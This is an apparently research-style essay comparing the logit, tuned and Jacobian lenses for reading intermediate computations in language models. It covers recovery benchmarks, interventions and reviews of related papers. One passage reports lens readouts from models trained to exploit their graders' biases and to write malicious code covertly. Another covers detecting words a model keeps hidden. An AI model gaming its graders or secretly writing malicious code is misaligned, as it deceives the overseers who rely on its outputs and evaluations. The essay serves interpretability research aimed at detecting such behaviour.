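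Entropy neurons carry information that the model uses but that no readout ranks high. The KL divergence partly captures their effect because it measures confidence as well as order, so a lens that missed the effect would be overconfident and score worse. But a researcher reading a list of tokens would see no sign of these neurons.

At intermediate layers, the logit lens misses any content stored in the null directions, except for its effect on the vector's length. The tuned lens's matrix can move this content into directions that the unembedding reads, but training rewards this only if the content helps predict the output.

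Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, connect entropy neurons to suppressed candidates. They gave models false statements followed by a matching prompt, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The small model Phi-1.5 answered "English". After they fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average values, it answered "Japanese".

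Such switches were rare. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had originally given neither the remembered answer nor the one in the text, 2.5% switched to the one in the text, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among prompts like the Kentucky one, where it had answered from memory, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. That seems right for a small number of prompts where a slight change in the logits is enough to reverse the top two tokens.

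### The right tool for a different question

A defender of the tuned lens could accept all of this and deny that it is a criticism. Belrose and colleagues built the lens to elicit latent predictions, the purpose named in their paper's title, so they trained it on the model's output. On this view, the lens should show "red" to someone who wants to know what the model is likely to say after the planet prompt. Anyone who used it to learn how the model reached that answer chose the wrong tool and misread the result.

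This is a fair defense of the tool, but a less convincing defense of how people choose between lenses. Belrose and colleagues present the tuned lens as a more reliable successor to the logit lens, which many researchers used to look for intermediate steps. If those researchers switch to the tuned lens because it has a lower KL divergence or perplexity, they also change the question they are asking, and they can't tell this from either score.

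As in the example of Switzerland and Bern, the lens could show "red" at a layer where the model had only identified the planet. So even a user who asks only about predictions has to be careful not to assume, as the word "latent" also implies, that a prediction is already there in the middle layers.

The objection to using the tuned lens to study intermediate content dates back at least to February 2024, less than a year after the lens was released. Wendler and colleagues explained that they chose the logit lens because the tuned lens would "optimize away" the English words they were looking for. The tuned lens is trained to map internal states to the final, non-English prediction, even if those states correspond to English. A few months earlier, Pal and colleagues had changed the training target to later tokens, but they did so to extend the tuned lens, not to criticize it.

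Wendler and colleagues argued from the training objective and did not report a test. But the result also depends on the training text. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's pretraining data and Chinese 0.13%. If a lens were trained on a similar mixture, the direction for "flower" would nearly always precede the English word, so training would do little to map it to the Chinese one. English words might still appear in that lens's output but not in the output of a lens trained mostly on Chinese text.

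## Tests against known intermediate values

Wendler and colleagues expected a tuned lens to hide intermediate values because of its training objective. An experimenter can test this by choosing prompts for which the model should compute a known value on the way to its answer, then counting how often each lens shows that value. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) compares the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens in this way. The tuned lens agreed best with the model's output and recovered the fewest intermediate values.

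### Six sets of prompts

The experimenters assembled six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they identified a word that the model should compute but that is neither in the input nor the predicted output:

- In the multihop set, the answer depends on an unstated fact, as the color of the fourth planet from the Sun depends on Mars.
- In the multilingual set, the prompt is in another language and the intermediate value is an English word.
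- In the order-of-operations set, it is a partial result in a calculation.
- In the association set, it is a concept that a passage evokes without naming.
- In the poetry set, it is the rhyme word for a line that the model has yet to write.
- In the typo set, it is the correct form of a misspelled word.

Each lens was applied at one chosen position per prompt. A value counted as recovered at $k$ if it was among the top $k$ tokens of the readout at one or more layers, and pass@k is the share of values recovered. Each lens's overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the value first scores 1.

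This area has a simple meaning. Let $r_i$ be the best rank that value $i$ reaches at any layer, and let $K$ be the largest $k$ on the plot. Value $i$ counts as recovered from $k = r_i$ onwards, so (treating $k$ as continuous)

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right)$$

If $K$ were 1,000, a value that peaked at rank 1 would contribute 1, one that peaked at rank 10 would contribute 0.67, and one that peaked at rank 100 would contribute 0.33. Moving a value from rank 100 to rank 10 therefore adds as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

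### The two orderings

The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multihop and association sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing.

The experimenters then measured output agreement for the same three lenses. The tuned lens had the lowest KL divergence from the final output at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens had the highest divergence through most of the network.

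| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of intermediate values | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
| KL to the final output, at most depths | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |

Of these lenses, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the final output was the worst at finding intermediate values. The experimenters call the Jacobian lens's poor agreement with the output "a feature rather than a defect", because nothing in how the lens is built favors predicting the output.

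The most informative part of the result is the gap between the logit lens and the tuned lens. A tuned lens normally starts out as the logit lens, so comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment on the effect of training with the KL objective. Here, that training improved agreement with the output but reduced the recovery of intermediate values.

The gap between the Jacobian lens and the other two is harder to interpret, because the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports that Jacobian lenses restricted to a single token only mildly outperformed the logit lens on these prompts. The reviewer attributes the rest of the gap to later tokens. This makes sense for a word like "basketball", which a model may retrieve as soon as it processes an athlete's name but is unlikely to output immediately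 afterwards. Later tokens can't explain why the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens, though, because neither lens includes effects on them.

### "Red" from layer 38 onward

The appendix also compares the three lenses on individual prompts. Layer numbers in this paper are percentages of the model's depth. For the question about the fourth planet's color, the Jacobian lens's top token was "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward.

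The other prompts followed the same pattern. The tuned lens showed the next letter when the input was the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, and whitespace when it was a poem or a face drawn in keyboard characters.

The experimenters suggest that the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what *kind* of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. If so, the "red" at layer 38 may not depend on Mars. One could check by asking for the color of the eighth planet, which is blue. If the tuned lens still showed "red" at layer 38, its prediction would be based only on the words "color" and "planet". If it showed "blue", the hidden state at that layer would already distinguish the two planets.

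The experimenters chose these prompts to illustrate how the lenses fail, so the examples don't indicate how often failures happen. "Mars" appeared further down the tuned lens's readout in some layers, as did the intermediate values in a translation prompt and an arithmetic prompt. Training had lowered the rank of these words without removing them, which the summary scores don't show. Someone who reads only the top token will miss these words, but software that looks up the rank of a particular word may find them.

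Competition for top ranks also affects the logit lens, and Brauer and colleagues measured how much. For the two-fact sums on DeepSeek V3, with ten dots as filler, they combined the logit-lens readouts across layers and dots into one ranked list. Both numbers being added were among the top two numeric tokens in 34.0% of the examples the model got right and 55.4% of those it got wrong. When the model was right, the sum often took one of the two places, so the lower percentage probably doesn't mean that it retrieved the facts less well.

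Part of the crowding comes from tokens that rank high for every prompt. To remove them, Brauer and colleagues subtracted each token's average probability over all examples before ranking. They then gave the top 50 tokens to another language model, which guessed the two numbers. Its first two guesses were right in 82.4% of examples, up from 73.8% without the subtraction. When the filler was a counting sequence instead of dots, the subtraction still helped this model but hurt a second one. The second model's first ten guesses included both numbers in 79.1% of examples, down from 90.6%, probably because the subtraction had suppressed digits that were also values of interest.

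Subtracting the average might help a tuned lens in the same way, by removing whatever its constant vector adds to every readout. It would have less effect on "red", which is specific to the prompt.

### How the design affects the result

The people who invented the Jacobian lens also designed the test. They tried several ways of computing the lens, using either a mean or a median over prompts, and scored them on the same kind of prompts as the test. This gives the lens a small advantage, since they could keep a version that happened to suit the test. But the versions performed similarly, and a lens averaged over only ten prompts already beat both of the other lenses, so tuning is unlikely to have produced the ranking. The team released its code and the raw prompts, so others can easily repeat the comparison.

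The tuned lens's near-zero recovery in two of the sets is partly due to the choice of position. The next token is a period in the association set and a newline in the poetry set, and a lens that predicts the output well should show those tokens.

This doesn't fully explain the tuned lens's poor results. On the association set, the logit lens read the same hidden states at the same periods and did nearly as well as the Jacobian lens. The concepts were therefore readable through the unembedding before any lens training, and the tuned lens no longer showed them after it. The tuned lens also came last on the four sets where the next token was not just punctuation or a newline.

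A different experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* complicates the explanation. The template lens, built from passages that end just before a given word, is also a linear predictor of the model's upcoming output. Yet on a benchmark of 50 single-token intermediate values, it recovered slightly more than the Jacobian lens did. A lens fitted to upcoming words can evidently still recover what the model computes along the way.

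Two differences between the template lens and the tuned lens might explain this. The template lens ranks only common words, so a period can't outrank a concept. Its directions also come from passages written for each word, whereas a tuned lens trains on ordinary text, where a few tokens dominate the loss. If so, a tuned lens trained on more balanced text and scored without punctuation might recover more. It probably wouldn't recover everything, since even the template lens sometimes gave the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate value.

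Counting a value as recovered if it appears at *any* layer favors lenses whose readouts change with depth. Across the 25 depths the paper reports, a lens with the same ten tokens at the top throughout offers only ten candidates for the right word, while a lens with ten new tokens at every depth offers 250. Suppose the word has a 5% chance of reaching the top ten at each depth. The lens would recover it 72% of the time if the depths were independent, but only 5% of the time if all the readouts were identical. The tuned lens is closer to the identical case, since it keeps returning "red" from layer 38 on.

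This rule barely raises the score of random noise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten random tokens at each of 25 depths would include the right word about 0.25% of the time. A lens that showed many loosely related words could gain much more. A good control is to score each readout against the intermediate value from a different prompt. Brauer and colleagues did something similar with DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations. The middle variable was among the top five decoded numbers in 94.8% of examples, compared with 1.3% when they scored each example against another example's decoded tokens.

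The same rule probably understates the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that an intermediate value often persists into late layers, where the logit lens works well. The logit lens then gets full credit for a value that the Jacobian lens showed at a much earlier layer. That difference could matter more than the total to a researcher who wants to know when a model computed something.

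All the values in the test are also single tokens. This restriction applies equally to all three lenses, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how much the lenses would reveal in general use. On 126 other multihop prompts, with intermediate values between one and four tokens long, the Jacobian lens's recovery fell sharply as the values got longer. For example, it could show at best "phot" for "photosynthesis".

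### Whether the intermediate value is really known

The experimenters infer the intermediate value from the task, but the model may not solve the task the way they assume. The review gives the example of a question asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne. A person would work out France and then Paris, but a model might combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city" and arrive at Paris without first identifying the country. A lens that showed "Paris" but never "France" would then not have missed any intermediate step.

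The reviewer thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate value changed the answer more often than swapping the answer itself did. If both words drew on a shared Frenchness, the two swaps should have worked about equally well. But in the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps did work about equally well on some prompts. The replication reproduced the paper's core claims, and the reviewer found the comparison of lenses persuasive.

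The reviewer explains why the tuned lens does worse by describing it as a linear regression between hidden states, which better describes a linear shortcut map. The explanation still applies to the tuned lens, since both methods can pick up concepts that merely tend to accompany the current ones.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It reports that in questions with several steps, the final answer can become decodable at an earlier layer than the entities that lead to it. The questions came from MQuAKE, which has two to four steps per question and labels the intermediate entities. Liu, Liu and colleagues kept only the questions for which the model answered both the full question and every step correctly, which left 408 for GPT-J-6B and 1,214 for Llama3-8B. They decoded the hidden states with Patchscopes.

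They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared. On Llama's four-step questions, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question. The first intermediate entity appeared later, at layer 5.6, at the subject's last token. If the model resolved each step in turn, the intermediate entity should have appeared before the final answer.

By this comparison, two-step questions showed no inversion. In Llama, the intermediate entity appeared at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token at layer 10.1. But at the last token itself, where people usually apply a lens, the intermediate entity appeared at layer 11.8, after the answer. A lens applied only there could show the answer first without any fault of its own. (An entity that never appears has no earliest layer, so these averages can cover different questions.)

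Like any powerful decoder, Patchscopes may carry out some of the remaining steps itself, because the hidden state it inserts into another prompt passes through the model's own layers. Readouts from very early layers are also noisy and can match an entity by accident, although the result for Llama's four-step questions held after Liu and colleagues applied their filters.

They therefore added an intervention, running the model again with noise added to the subject and replacing single hidden states in the normal run with their counterparts from the noisy one. They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They conclude that early recall of the answer, which they compare to intuition, can help the model select that answer, and that the effect is stronger in the weaker model and on questions with more steps.

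An early answer is therefore not always caused by the lens. In the planet example the lens is still the likelier cause, because the question has only two steps and the other two lenses both show "Mars" before "red" in the same model. But those lenses could be showing "red" later than the model computes it. An intervention at layer 38 would be better evidence than any of the readouts. If changing the color there doesn't affect the answer but changing the planet does, then the tuned lens showed "red" too early.

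### Two comparisons that found little difference

Brauer and colleagues also fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3, to check whether their logit-lens results depended on the lens. They used 100 passages from Wikipedia and aimed the lens at the last layer. They then compared the two lenses on 244 two-fact sums that the model answered correctly. At every layer and position, they asked whether the highest-ranked integer was the value in question. Both lenses did best in the same places:

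| Value | Best layer and position | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | Layer 50, at the label before the dots | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second number | Layer 51, at a dot | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | Layer 59, at the answer position | 88.5% | 88.1% |

The differences are three, five and one examples out of 244. On this task, the Jacobian lens did no better than a method that needs no fitting.

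This conflicts with the Anthropic results less than it seems to. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so both numbers were easiest to read more than 80% of the way through the model. At similar depths in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts of the logit lens and Jacobian lens were already converging, and most of the Jacobian lens's advantage came in earlier layers. Ranking only integers also removes competition from all other tokens. Brauer and colleagues did this for a good reason. A Jacobian lens aimed at DeepSeek's last layer raises all the number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network, so a score based on the full vocabulary could have made the lens look better than it was.

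At the answer position, the sum is what the model outputs next, not an intermediate value. A tuned lens would presumably do well on it too. Brauer and colleagues did not include one because, they argue, its training biases it towards the eventual output. That choice is reasonable, but it means their study doesn't test the claim about the tuned lens.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* does compare a tuned lens with the logit lens, and reports near-perfect agreement. At each step of a model's written reasoning, the experimenters asked whether the lens gave the correct final answer enough probability to count as a belief. The two lenses gave the same yes-or-no verdict at these rates:

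| Model and task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, planning | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 99.4% |

These figures don't conflict with the Anthropic comparison, because they concern the final answer, which nobody disputes a tuned lens can show. Two lenses could agree at every step on whether the answer "red" has passed a threshold, while one ranks the intermediate value "Mars" second and the other ranks it two hundredth.

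The agreement may also be weaker evidence about the lenses than it seems. The experimenters fitted their tuned lens on 30 examples, compared with roughly 65 million tokens in the original recipe. If it started from the logit lens, as the original did, training may have left it close to the logit lens. Agreement rates are also high when one verdict is rare. If each lens gave a positive verdict at 0.4% of steps, and never at the same step, they would still agree 99.2% of the time. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the wider study includes many steps where the logit lens gave the answer a high probability. A measure of agreement corrected for chance would settle the question.

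The experimenters conclude that the logit lens's assumption of linearity introduces no systematic bias. That is plausible for their yes-or-no measure, but it doesn't imply that a tuned lens and a logit lens are interchangeable for reading intermediate values.

### Words that the model has to hold back

Multihop questions leave some doubt about what the model computed, but telling the model what to think about removes most of it. In one set of experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude copied a sentence while concentrating on something unrelated, such as citrus fruits or the value of 3² − 2. The Jacobian lens showed "orange" in the first case, and "nine" followed by "seven" in the second, at a position where the model was writing the middle of the word "crookedly".

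These experiments had a baseline for false alarms, which the pass@k comparison lacks. Without the instruction, the target almost never reached the top of the readout. The experimenters also compared lenses on some prompts, including the arithmetic one. The logit lens showed "nine" and then "seven" as well, but output predictions displaced "nine" from the tuned lens's top ranks.

Earlier studies had used the logit lens to find words that a model had learned to keep secret. The Anthropic team tried a milder version of this test, with seven prompts that asked the model to think of something in a category without revealing it yet. While the model was still reading the request, the item it would later name was already at or near the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking. This was usually not the case in the base model, before any training as an assistant.

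The experiment used only seven prompts, and the experimenters identified the hidden item from the model's later answer. If a model nearly always gives the same animal, the readout could reflect that default rather than a hidden choice it had already made. The comparison with the base model makes this less likely, though an assistant may have stronger defaults.

A larger experiment tested whether the model internally uses a word that it has to avoid saying. Each of 63 prompts implied something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants and the Louvre to imply France. For this prompt, the experimenters asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They removed the Jacobian lens's direction for the implied word, in this case "France", from the hidden states.

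Removing this direction between layers 38 and 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France when told to, but when told to avoid France, it failed about five times as often. Removing the same direction between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The model therefore appears to use an early representation of the word to keep itself from saying it. Training a lens to match the output would discourage it from showing this word, since the output gives the word little probability when the model successfully avoids it.

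The same paper applies the Jacobian lens to two models trained to misbehave. The readouts included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. Neither case had a single correct word to look for, so one can't compute a recovery rate.

A model trained to withhold one specific word would be the best test for all three lenses. The experimenter would know the word from the training and wouldn't have to guess how the model solves a task. The experimenter could apply the lenses at a position where the next token is an ordinary word, to avoid the problem with periods and newlines. If the tuned lens ranked the secret word far lower than the logit lens did at the same layers, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything but the tuned lens's training.

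### Changing the hidden state along a lens's directions

A readout can contain the right word without using the direction that the model itself uses. In the erasure experiment by Belrose and colleagues, the directions that influenced the tuned lens also tended to influence the model. This is evidence against the lens relying on directions that the model doesn't use, but it provides little evidence about whether the lens misses directions that the model does use. For example, a direction for "Mars" could influence the model but have almost no effect on a lens that had learned to show "red".

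For each lens, the Anthropic team removed the hidden state's component along the lens's direction for the known intermediate word, then measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On the multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's.

A larger change doesn't necessarily mean a better lens. The Jacobian lens finds its directions by measuring effects on later layers, so removing those directions should have larger effects. Removing a component that makes up more of the hidden state will also do more damage, whatever it represents.

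Swapping one value for another is a stricter test, because the model has to give a particular new answer. The experimenters swapped the components for two intermediate values, such as two planets, and checked whether the model's top token became the answer for the new value. In all three Claude models, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along either of the other two lenses' directions. Disruption alone would be unlikely to produce the right new answer so reliably.

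The choice of how hard to push also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports an experiment that removed the logit lens's direction for the final answer. With $\hat d$ as that direction (of length 1), the new hidden state was

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this sets the component along $\hat d$ to zero. At $\alpha = 10$ it leaves a component nine times as large as the original, in the opposite direction. The experimenters tried strengths from 1 to 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. In the most affected case, a 32-billion-parameter model on a planning task, the answer switched between right and wrong in 11 of 20 examples. But some altered outputs degenerated into repeated fragments of the answer word. These results show that the direction is connected to the answer, but they overstate how much the model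 normally depends on it.

In Claude Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed the partial results of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order: 21, then 42, then 49. The best check on these readouts changed the model's hidden states without using lens directions. For each partial result, the experimenters averaged the hidden states over many prompts where that result had its true value and over prompts where it had some other value, then added the difference between the averages to the hidden state at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 only around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The lens had first shown each number at these same layers, so in this case its readouts were correct about both the values and the timing.

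### What the Jacobian lens misses

Even the lens with the best recovery misses some information that the model uses. In the same calculation, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readout showed the finished sum, 21, but swapping the components that the lens assigns to 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The model had evidently added the two numbers using directions that have no label in the lens.

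The lens's clearest misses involve properties of a text, such as tense. The experimenters gave Claude a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. Its prediction fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens's readout. When they instead asked when the events happened, "past" appeared while Claude read the same passage. They also built a linear probe for tense from the part of the hidden state that the lens's strongest directions don't cover. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's value by six standard deviations, even though "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

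In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly noise. These layers may hold nothing that a single word could name. Or the average derivative may become unreliable when it passes back through so many nonlinear layers, in which case a better way of computing it could reveal values that the lens currently misses.
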